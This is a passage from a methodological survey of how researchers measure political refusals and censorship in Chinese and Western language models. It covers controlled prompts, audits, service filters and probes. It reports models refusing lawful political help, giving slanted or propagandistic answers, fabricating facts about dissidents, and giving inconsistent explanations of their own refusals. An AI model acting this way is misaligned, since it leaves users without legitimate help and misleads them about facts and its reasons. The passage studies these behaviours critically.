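Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese-developed models. The effect of organising barely changed, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points in English to 18 in Chinese. This is partly because 23 per cent of political responses in Chinese were heavily qualified or deflecting answers that gave only part of the help, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting those answers as non-compliance widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points, which is still only about half the gap in English. Writing in Chinese may itself suggest a Chinese setting, whatever cities the prompt names, but the experiment did not test this.

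The researchers also asked the models whether each of the same prompts involves organising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labelled 95.2 per cent of the solo political requests as non-mobilising and 99.8 per cent of the organising requests as mobilising. Yet in the English experiment, these models had refused about a fifth of the requests they labelled non-mobilising, ranging from 8 per cent for Kimi to 35 per cent for DeepSeek. Broad refusal in these three models therefore doesn't come from an inability to tell opinion from mobilisation.

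Unlike the other three models, Doubao declined to label 61 of the 72 cases about political organising in China, and only one other case. Its restriction covers even a harmless question about the request, so the test can't show whether Doubao can draw the distinction. For the other three, a correct label shows that the model can draw the distinction when asked, but not that it computes the same distinction when deciding whether to help.

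How often the models refused was essentially unrelated to how well their refusals held up against reworded requests.

### Why comparing groups of models is harder

Comparing models from different countries lacks the control of paired prompts, because nobody can change only a model's country of origin. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese-developed and US models on 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as manipulating an election, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese-developed models refused 88.8 per cent of the political requests and the US models refused 64.7 per cent, a difference of 24.1 points. On the non-political requests, the rates were 100 and 94.3 per cent, a difference of 5.7 points. The gap was therefore 18.4 points larger on political requests.

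The researchers tested that figure by calculating the excess for all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. The excess was at least as large in 17 of them, so *p* = 17/70 = 0.243. The result also depends on which US models are included. Gemini refused only 20.7 per cent of the political requests, and leaving out Gemini and GPT-4o changes the excess to −0.9 points. This comparison is therefore not good evidence that Chinese-developed models as a group are especially strict about politics. The contrast between places still holds because it compares each model with itself.

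Even within a single model, the features an experiment holds constant can affect the result. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied whether asking a model to adopt a persona, such as a Black or Muslim person, makes it refuse harmless tasks. The study combined 15 personas with nine wordings, three tasks and 16 models released up to 2024. On average, the models refused 1.4 per cent of requests to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 14.7 per cent of requests to rate offensive language. Researchers who used only the offensive-language task could have mistaken an effect of that task for a general effect of personas.

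Varying more features would help, but a full factorial design, which tests every combination, soon requires many prompts. Fifteen personas and nine wordings give 135 versions of each text. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues instead sampled ten versions of each text at random, keeping personas and wordings balanced across the set. Their sample can still be used to estimate the average effect of each feature, but it contains less data on each combination.

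### Graded ladders

Minimal pairs show that a feature affects the model's response. To find how much of the feature it takes to change the response, researchers write a ladder of requests containing increasing amounts of it. If refusals rise steadily along the ladder, and no other property increases with the feature, the result supports the claim that refusal depends on the amount of that feature.

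*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* tests prompts at four levels of intensity: neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. The prompts cover eight subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, and each has a counterpart about a non-Chinese event. Xinjiang, for example, is paired with the internment of Japanese Americans. Some Chinese models refused Tiananmen questions at every level, while Phi-4 refused only at the upper two, for example when a prompt called Xi Jinping a dictator. The paper interprets these Chinese models' refusals as a restriction on the topic, and Phi-4's as the result of general safety training, triggered by inflammatory wording.

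That reading is plausible, but the ladder has only one prompt per subject at each level. Four prompts are enough to detect a model that refuses everything about Tiananmen but too few to locate a threshold, since an odd phrase in one of them could shift the measured threshold by a whole level.

It is hard to build a ladder of requests that differ only in how harmful they are. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 requests across ten topics and five levels of harm, with two paraphrases of each. That gives far more data per level, but the requests at the highest level come from an existing dataset, so they may differ from the rest in style as well as harm.

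A researcher can also choose to vary a property that has little effect on the model's refusals. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to write misleading replies to 80 claims, which included established facts, contested opinions and falsehoods. Average refusal rates hardly differed: 27.1 per cent for true claims, 23.2 per cent for contested ones and 25.5 per cent for false ones. But changing how the request was framed shifted one model's refusal rate by nearly 100 percentage points. The framings changed the stated purpose, the role and the output format together, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the shift.

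### Fitting a curve to a ladder

A logistic curve turns a ladder into two numbers. If *s* is the level of the prompt, the curve is

*p*(refuse | *s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*s* − *m*))).

The midpoint *m* is the level of intensity at which the model refuses 50 per cent of prompts, and the slope *k* describes how abruptly it switches from answering to refusing. Suppose an auditor writes 20 prompts at each of four levels of intensity and gives each prompt to a model once. The numbers in this example are invented.

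| Level | Refusals out of 20 | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Neutral | 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 2. Pointed | 4 | 20% | 21.9% |
| 3. Accusatory | 13 | 65% | 62.7% |
| 4. Provocative | 18 | 90% | 90.9% |

The best-fitting curve has a midpoint of *m* = 2.71 and a slope of *k* = 1.79. The boundary therefore lies between the pointed and accusatory levels, somewhat nearer the accusatory one. Each step up the ladder multiplies the odds of refusal by e^1.79, or about 6. The change is gradual, with the refusal rate rising from 10 to 90 per cent over 2 ln 9 / 1.79 ≈ 2.5 levels. With 80 responses, the auditor can estimate the midpoint fairly well but the slope only roughly, since the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 2.4 to 3.0 for the midpoint and 1.1 to 2.5 for the slope.

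The slope also depends on treating the levels as equally spaced, but the step from neutral to pointed may differ in size from the step from accusatory to provocative.

Some refusal patterns don't let the curve locate a midpoint. If another model refused 19 or 20 of the prompts at every level, perhaps because of a restriction on the whole topic, its midpoint would lie at some unknown point below the lowest level. The auditor should then report the flat refusal rate and look for a boundary along another feature, such as the subject. If a model refused nothing at levels 1 and 2 and everything at levels 3 and 4, the fitted slope would grow without limit, and any midpoint between 2 and 3 would fit equally well. Locating the midpoint would then require new prompts between those two levels.

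Martorell and colleagues varied whether the party losing power was an individual, a group or a society, and fitted a logistic model to the results. The refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent for requests to take power from an individual to 41.3 per cent for requests to take it from a society. Varying the party in the same way had no detectable effect on control requests that shifted no power, so the size of the party alone doesn't explain the rise.

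In their fit, each step multiplied the odds of refusal by 4 after allowing for differences between prompts and models, but the average rates imply that the odds only about doubled. The averages show a smaller change because models and prompts have thresholds at different levels, and averaging their curves produces a flatter one. A gentle slope in pooled data can therefore hide a sharp change in every model.

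### Paraphrase neighbourhoods

The same ambiguity exists within one model. In the invented example, the model refused 13 of the 20 accusatory prompts. It might refuse each prompt 65 per cent of the time, or it might always refuse 13 particular wordings and always answer the other seven. Running each prompt several times would show which is happening. Testing many wordings of the same request shows how much the response depends on phrasing, and whether an apparent effect of meaning persists when the wording changes.

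Anonto and colleagues built their paraphrase corpus, ParaGuard, to study this kind of dependence. They ran the models at temperature 0, with a fixed safety instruction around each prompt. For a rejected prompt *r* and each of its five nearest accepted neighbours *a*, they calculated a confusion score,

*CS*(*a*, *r*) = 0.4 *D* + 0.1 *P* + 0.5 *U*,

where *D* is the average difference between the model's representations of the words, *P* is the difference in the probabilities it assigns to them, and *U* is the difference in perplexity, a measure of how surprising each prompt is to the model. The average over the five neighbours is the prompt's confusion index. The confusion rate is the share of rejected prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index.

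| Model | Prompts rejected (%) | Confusion rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2 | 50.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1 | 47.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 40.9 |
| o3 | 8.2 | 29.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 20.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7 | 0.4 |

A model that rejects more prompts doesn't always have a higher confusion rate. OpenAI's o3 rejected more prompts than Mistral 7B but had a lower confusion rate, and Qwen 3 rejected more than twice as many as Qwen 2.5, also with a lower confusion rate. Within Mistral 7B, the confusion rate was lower for rejections of risky-looking paraphrases (28 per cent) than for rejections of safe prompts worded much like the originals (59 per cent), though these rates are based on only about 18 and 32 rejections, respectively.

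The confusion rate exaggerates differences between models because it depends on a threshold. The average index was 0.737 for Mistral 7B and 0.670 for Qwen 3, a difference of about 10 per cent. But the confusion rates differ a hundredfold, because Mistral's average is just below the cut-off of 0.75 while Qwen's is more than two standard deviations below it.

A more serious problem is that the score rises as the model processes the rejected and accepted prompts more differently. The calculation always uses the five nearest accepted prompts, however distant, and they need not be paraphrases of the rejected one. A rejected prompt with no close accepted neighbour can therefore score highly even when the model has been consistent. This probably affects Llama 2 most, since it rejected about 60 per cent of the corpus, leaving fewer accepted prompts for comparison. It would be easier to interpret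 a direct count of how often a model accepts some paraphrases of a prompt and rejects others.

Even with a better metric, unstable refusals would complicate the idea of a sharp boundary. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same response each time to the same string, so most contradictions between paraphrases come from the wording. The model may refuse one version of a request and answer another, so a boundary that is sharp between individual strings can be irregular when mapped by meaning. Repeating the same prompt measures variation from random sampling, but only testing more paraphrases shows how much the wording matters. An auditor who can make 100 queries about one request will often learn more from asking 20 wordings five times each than from asking one wording 100 times.

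### What prompt experiments leave open

Controlled experiments can reveal only restrictions that depend on the features researchers chose to vary. The researchers took place, organising and stance from a theory of Chinese censorship, so those 216 prompts would not have revealed a restriction on, say, a company's name or a minor historical figure. A large effect also doesn't show that a feature is the most important one, because the feature may be a proxy for something the researchers did not vary, such as the legal risk to the user.

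The prompts are also artificial. Liu and colleagues used uniform templates to keep everything else constant, so every request comes from a self-described ordinary citizen and has much the same stiff phrasing. Real users ask shorter questions, add personal details and follow up when an answer is evasive. Both this experiment and the one by Martorell and colleagues used single messages with reasoning switched off, and models may respond differently in a long conversation or with reasoning switched on. Repeating a few of the contrasts with prompts adapted from real conversations would show how far the effects carry over.

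The experiments also cannot identify which stage of training made a model sensitive to a feature of the prompt. They show only that changing the feature changes the response. Liu and colleagues list three possible origins for the breadth of the Chinese-developed models' refusals: developers' caution under uncertain rules, spillover from safety training on other subjects, and the mix of texts in the training data. Any of the three could produce the same pattern of refusals. Separating the effects of different training stages requires comparing checkpoints or related models.

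## Audits of Chinese and Western models

Controlled experiments isolate the effect of one feature, but only for the requests that researchers write to test it. Audits cover a wider range of requests. An auditor sends a large set of questions or requests to a model or chat service as users encounter it, and records how often it refuses, deflects, or gives a slanted or false answer. The effect of any one feature is harder to isolate in an audit, because two models or two topics differ in many ways at once.

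### Questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually. For most models, they ran 100 conversations, asking the questions in a new random order each time. They counted a response as a refusal if it was short and contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

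The four Chinese-developed models refused questions in Chinese far more often than the five American models did. BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese-developed models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

The results on accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek's rate of complete inaccuracy was about 22 per cent, and the GPT models' rates were 6 to 10 per cent. BaiChuan's rate was 8.3 per cent, within the GPT range, but it refused so often that it had fewer chances to be wrong. If the 8.3 per cent is a share of all its responses, including refusals, about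 21 per cent of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate.

Some inaccurate answers disputed the premise of the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese-developed model replied that no official information identified him as a democracy activist. Other answers left out the main point, such as an account of China's internet policy that never mentioned the Great Firewall. Still others were fabricated. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu acknowledge that a fabrication like this could be an ordinary error by a model with little data on the subject.

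The gap in refusals could also have an innocent explanation, such as weaker models or different training data. To test this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss openly and look up on Baidu. The Chinese-developed models refused these much less often than the other questions, whereas a general weakness would have affected both kinds. The gap with the American models also shrank.

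Training data is harder to rule out as an explanation, because decades of censorship have reduced the amount of Chinese text on the sensitive subjects. However, although models refused more often in Chinese than in English, this difference was much smaller than the one between the two groups of models. A restriction learned only from censored Chinese text probably wouldn't carry over to English so fully.

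ChatGLM refused least of the four and was the only one whose tested version predated China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Regulation could explain the difference, but so could ChatGLM's academic origins, and one model isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Pan and Xu make no causal claim. Seven of the nine models they tested date from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, date from 2025, so the figures describe the first wave of Chinese chat models better than later ones.

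### Filters in Chinese chat services

Pan and Xu queried the models through APIs, so some of the refusals they counted may have come from filters rather than the models themselves. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), separated the two by recording the traffic between the browser and the server. In March 2025, their automated browser typed 80 sensitive questions into Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. It asked each question five times in each of English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 1,200 attempts per service.

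The services can block questions at three stages. An input filter can reject the question before the model starts work. Some services can also stop during or after a web search. An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can replace it with an error message. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a warning about inappropriate content.

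Filters blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once on Baidu-Chat, 117 on Kimi, 88 on DeepSeek, 62 on Qwen and 14 on Doubao. The models themselves refused much less often. Ablove and colleagues list 36 refusals and 230 blocks for DeepSeek, and 8 refusals and 384 blocks for Kimi. An auditor who counted blocks as refusals would overstate DeepSeek's refusals about sevenfold.

The lower counts are still only a minimum for what the weights restrict, because an input filter may block questions that the model would also have refused. But in 62 per cent of DeepSeek's blocks, the model had already begun to answer.

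Four of the five services had input filters that blocked the same questions in every run. Output filters were much less predictable. Of the 349 versions that an output filter blocked at least once, only 29 were blocked in all five runs. An output filter responds to the wording of the model's answer, so its decision can change with each sampled answer. From outside, a question that is blocked in only some runs looks as if it lies near the model's own decision boundary.

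DeepSeek's service blocked 78 per cent of attempts in which it completed a web search and 12 per cent of those in which it skipped the search, excluding questions stopped at input. The search may not be the cause, since the service may search mainly when a question is about a sensitive event. Even so, an audit with search switched off tests a different system from the one many people use.

The traffic records also contain a slanted answer. Qwen was asked five times in Simplified Chinese why China had dismissed its foreign minister, Qin Gang. One answer described the change as a normal rotation of officials, while the other four reported the dismissal and the alleged affair behind it.

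### When the reasoning and the answer diverge

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so auditors can compare the two. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives articles censored in China. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They then split each topic into its component words and calculated

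relevance = 100 × (number of topic words in the answer) / (number of topic words in the reasoning).

If the reasoning contained four of the topic's words and the answer contained one, the score would be 25.

DeepSeek's service blocked 12 topics outright, four with an error message and eight with an empty reply. For another 72 topics, or 11.1 per cent of the 646, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's words. Blocks and off-topic answers were most common for legal institutions, politics and history. The researchers found neither in topics about technology or the environment, although Chinese censors had also suppressed articles on those subjects.

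Twenty comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the Suez Canal blockage, produced no answers of this kind. That result alone is weak evidence, because even if the comparison topics had the same 11 per cent rate, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that none of the 20 produced such an answer. The relevance scores are more persuasive, because they were significantly higher for the comparison topics, both for specific events and for general themes.

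Counting words is a rough way to detect a restriction. An answer that discusses a protest without using any word from the topic's title would score zero, while a slanted answer that repeats the title would get the maximum score. The 72 cases could therefore include harmless paraphrases and miss some restricted answers.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers used words such as "government", "transparency" and "objective" less often than V3's did. On general themes, they more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are both common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

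This comparison is confounded because V3 received the reasoning as its prompt and may have written a commentary on it instead of answering the original request. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension" and "core", which would be natural in a commentary and have little to do with politics.

The divergence also does not show that the restriction is in R1's weights, because DeepSeek had not made clear whether any filter acts between the reasoning and the final answer. Repeating the test on the published weights, without DeepSeek's servers, would settle that.

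### Different answers in English and Chinese

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* avoids the filters by testing open-weight models directly. It compares 32 English prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party with 16 in Chinese. The slant scores run from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party talking points) and exclude refusals.

| Model | Refused in English (%) | Refused in Chinese (%) | Slant in Chinese |
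|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-Z1 9B | 0 | 18.8 | 3.75 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0 | 18.8 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 0 | 12.5 | 3.54 |
| Phi-4 | 0 | 18.8 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.5 | 25.0 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

The English prompts cover four levels of intensity, from neutral to provocative, while the Chinese prompts cover only the upper two. This hardly matters for the first four models, because they refused nothing in English at any level. For Qwen3 8B, it could explain the whole difference. That model refused four of 32 English prompts (12.5 per cent) and four of 16 Chinese prompts (25 per cent). If all four English refusals came at the upper two levels, the rates on comparable prompts would be identical.

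The same mismatch weakens the paper's contrast between Phi-4, which refused only provocative prompts, and models that refused a topic at every level. According to these figures, Phi-4 refused prompts only from the Chinese set, which contained no mild prompts.

The slant scores vary widely among Chinese developers, and even between models from the same developer. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave clearly slanted answers in Chinese, while the Chinese answers from its GLM-4 were close to neutral. Human readers found a similar spread when they assessed 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. They labelled 94 per cent of Qwen2.5's answers and 78 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's as propaganda. They labelled none of GLM-4's answers as propaganda and judged 88 per cent of them accurate. The fourth model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, evaded the question in 59 per cent of its answers.

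The paper also argues that the Qwen family moved from refusing to giving slanted answers. Qwen2.5 (September 2024) refused one of the 16 Chinese prompts, Qwen3 (April 2025) refused four, and the two Qwen3.5 models (February 2026) refused none, while the slant score rose from 4.33 to 5.00. The evidence for this shift is weak. A difference of four refusals to none in sets of 16 would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time, and the judge model tagged two of Qwen3.5 9B's replies as refusals.

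Qwen2.5 already gave slanted answers to almost every question it answered, so the slant was not new in Qwen3.5. The data better support the claim that Qwen3.5 gave strongly slanted answers while refusing little or nothing.

### What eight prompts can show

The same paper screened 46 hosted models from 28 developers, comparing how often each censored questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and matched questions about events elsewhere. The gap is the first percentage minus the second. The first version of the screen used eight questions of each kind, so one changed response moved the gap by 12.5 percentage points. With 32 of each kind, one changed response moved it by about 3 points, and several of the most striking results disappeared or reversed.

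| Model | Gap with 8 questions | Gap with 32 questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2 | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 | +74 |

Small samples often produce gaps by chance. Suppose a model refuses 10 per cent of questions on any subject, so that its true gap is zero. With eight questions of each kind, it would show a gap of 25 points or more, in one direction or the other, about 19 per cent of the time. Among 46 such models, about nine would look biased. With 32 questions of each kind, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent, and probably none of the 46 would look biased.

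Sampling error of this kind can't explain the change in Kimi K2, though. If the model answered every matched question, a gap of 88 points corresponds to seven censored questions out of eight, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 47 to nearly 100 per cent. A gap of 9 points corresponds to about three out of 32, with an interval from 2 to 25 per cent, so the intervals don't overlap. And if the 32 questions included the original eight, seven censored answers alone would have produced a rate of 22 per cent.

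Something else must have changed. The first eight questions may have been unusually sensitive, the hosted service may have behaved differently the second time, or the model may also have refused some of the matched questions. An auditor could find out by asking the original eight questions again.

The larger screen produced usable data for 38 models. Four had gaps above 20 points: ERNIE and Qwen3 8B (74 each), Amazon's Nova (38) and a model from Meituan (21). Four more had gaps between 10 and 20 points, and GLM-4.5-Air had a 10-point gap in the opposite direction. The remaining 29, including GPT-5.4 and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, were within 10 points of zero.

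*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* describes the leading Western models as showing no discrimination, but a model could censor three of 32 answers and stay within a 10-point band, so the screen could miss a narrow restriction. The screen also dropped eight models because of API errors, which made several Qwen services unusable. The paper suggests that filters may have caused some of these errors. If so, the screen excluded some of the most restricted systems.

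Qwen3 8B's 74-point gap is also hard to reconcile with the language comparison, in which it refused 12.5 per cent of English prompts. The screen may have counted slanted answers as censorship, or the hosted version may have behaved differently.

### Requests to criticise a government

Western models that answer questions about Chinese politics may still decline to criticise the Chinese government. The most direct evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

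The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, the requests targeted a named leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole. The testers sent each request to every model five times, in English and from Australia, with the cloud hosts' optional content filters switched off. They collected 13,524 responses. The table gives the percentage that were refusals.

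| Request | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---:|---:|
| Write a critical protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14 | 34 |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41 | 41 |
| Justify violence or depict it in satire | 94 | 92 |

Refusal rates differed between the restrictive places and the others only for requests for criticism. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusing these requests were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 2.8 to 27, partly because there were only ten places to compare. The Board also counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, so these figures include some cases where the model wrote a flyer but left out the criticism.

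The average conceals very different models:

| Model | Criticism refused, permissive places (%) | Criticism refused, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests regardless of where they were set, which suggests a general tendency to refuse political writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals depended far more on the target. It wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts, but none against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. It sometimes justified a refusal by citing a rule against criticising any political leader, which its other flyers contradict, so a model's explanation of its own refusal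 is poor evidence of where the boundary lies.

The models may have learned to follow local speech laws, as some of their replies suggested. Caution about users' safety could also produce the gap, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Taiwan helps test both explanations because criticism of the government is legal and fairly safe there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless refused 47.5 per cent of requests for criticism about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. Local law and danger to the user don't explain this difference well, but a learned association between Taiwan and political sensitivity might.

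The Oversight Board's table on Taiwan seems to have the wrong model names on several rows. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25 per cent, although the main text reports that this model refused no request for criticism. The averages match the main text if that row belongs to DeepSeek-V3.2. The two Claude rows are consistent with the rest of the report.

Refusal rates on opinion questions were equal, but the content of the answers differed. Models were more likely to advise supporting the permissive governments and to deny that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Of 232 such denials about restrictive governments, 57 per cent mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 per cent for permissive places, so many were probably warnings to the user rather than praise for the government. This explanation fits DeepSeek-V3.2 less well, because it answered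 all 60 opinion questions about China and favoured the authorities every time.

### Restrictions that change over time

Each of these audits tested models at one point in time, but a hosted model can change without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that prompts models every two weeks to repeat the text of the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Because the model only has to copy the text, it can't fail through ignorance of the subject.

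Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the pages, GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent, and DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. Although these overall rates are similar, the models refused different subjects. On topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31 per cent of pages in each language, GPT-4.1 refused 4.9 per cent and GPT-5 refused 0.4 per cent. GPT-4.1's refusals clustered on US political figures, most often Joe Biden, then Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

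That cluster suggests a political restriction, but length may explain part of it. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8 per cent of its refusals, and pages about presidents tend to be long. From mid-August, the system shortened such pages and tried again, and some retries succeeded. But the model also cited length when it refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet copied longer pages more than 380 times, so length can't be the whole explanation. A fair test would compare political and non-political pages of equal length.

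The monitoring also detected sudden changes. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent between 18 August and 1 September. Each topic has at most ten pages, so no more than four pages account for the rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent when it stopped copying two pages, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 per cent shortly afterwards.

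To check that the abortion results weren't random variation, the researchers ran four of the pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Page | Result in regular monitoring | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---:|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

At a refusal rate of 75 per cent, a single query gets an answer a quarter of the time, which may be why the regular monitoring had recorded the third page as unrestricted. Nobody had run the same pages 100 times before the rise, so these repeats show where the boundary lay afterwards but not how far it had moved.

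The paper notes that Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion pills that same week, and that negotiations over Gaza were in the news when refusals on Israel rose. Only timing connects these events to the changes in the figures. OpenAI announced no policy change on abortion, and refusals on Israel rose in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-5 or OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

### Why the results differ

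Western models look almost unrestricted on Chinese politics in some audits and heavily restricted in others. The results make more sense when grouped by task.

| Task | Western models tested | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Answer questions about Chinese politics (Pan and Xu) | Five GPT and Llama models | 0 to 2.8 |
| Copy encyclopedia pages on topics sensitive in China (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*) | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 4.9 and 0.4 |
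| Help with lawful political activity set in China (Liu and colleagues) | Four US models | 22.9 |
| Write criticism of restrictive governments (Oversight Board) | Eight models | About 34 |

Developers have reasons to train models to be more cautious about helping with political action than about answering factual questions. Helping with a petition or a rally means contributing to something that could get the user into trouble, and writing a flyer means taking a side, while a factual answer only reports what happened. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to be even-handed in politics, and its models gave few direct opinions about any government. That kind of policy explains a high refusal rate everywhere, as with GPT-5.2, but not why Claude Sonnet 4.5 would criticise one head of state and not another.

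The models in the table also differ in age, so the task may not account for all of the increase. But the Oversight Board's results show that the task matters even within a single set of models, since the gap between places appeared for criticism but not for opinions.

DeepSeek's figures also vary, though less widely. The service and the API refused or blocked between 13 and 36 per cent of sensitive material in 2025, depending on the audit. Qiu and colleagues found the lowest rate when they invited the model to comment on a topic, which let it choose a safe angle. Pan and Xu found the highest using direct questions about dissidents and protests, which gave it less choice of angle. With the optional filters off, hosted versions of DeepSeek's models still refused 30 to 35 per cent of requests to criticise restrictive governments, which suggests that much of the restriction is in the weights.

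The Kimi results show that a model's behavior on one task can be a poor guide to its behavior on another. Kimi K2 was among the neutral models in the 32-question screen, but Liu and colleagues found that its successor, K2.6, was among the models reluctant to help with lawful political activity in China. The restriction may be new in K2.6, or K2 may already have had it for a kind of request that the screen did not include.

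## Probing: what a model recognises before it refuses

GLM-Z1 answered every English question about Tiananmen but refused some of the Chinese ones. It may represent the English questions as sensitive and answer them anyway, or it may represent the sensitivity only in Chinese. Its answers don't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers use probes to test what information the model's activations contain before it starts writing. It is easy to build a probe that gets a perfect score without showing anything about how the model represents sensitivity, so the controls matter more than the score.

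### How to train a probe

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* uses a standard method. It starts with 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 24 matched controls on other subjects. The researcher runs each prompt through the model and saves the activation of the last token at one layer, since that token can carry information from the whole prompt. In Qwen3 8B, this activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. The 48 lists form the rows of a table, *X*. A second list, *y*, contains +1 for each sensitive prompt and −1 for each control.

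Training the probe means finding 4,096 weights, one for each column, that give sensitive prompts a positive total and controls a negative one. The paper uses ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. The weights *w* define a direction in activation space. To classify a prompt, the researcher multiplies its activation by the weights, adds up the results and checks the sign. Repeating this at about a dozen layers shows how early in the model's computation the information appears.

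### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

The probes classified all 48 prompts correctly in all nine models, at every layer tested. In Qwen3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, the same method also separated food from technology, science from history, and geography from music without a mistake, so perfect accuracy doesn't by itself show that the models have a dedicated representation of political sensitivity.

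A stricter test kept the political prompts but randomly shuffled their "sensitive" and "control" labels, making the labels meaningless. Over 200 shuffles, the probes for Qwen3 8B still scored 100 per cent at every layer from layer 3 onward.

The reason is that the probe has far more weights than there are prompts. Each prompt adds one equation, which sets the weighted sum of its activation values equal to its label, so there are 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless one prompt's activation is an exact linear combination of the others, the equations have a solution for each of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible sets of labels. The ridge penalty stops the probe from matching the labels exactly, but the probe only has to get their signs right.

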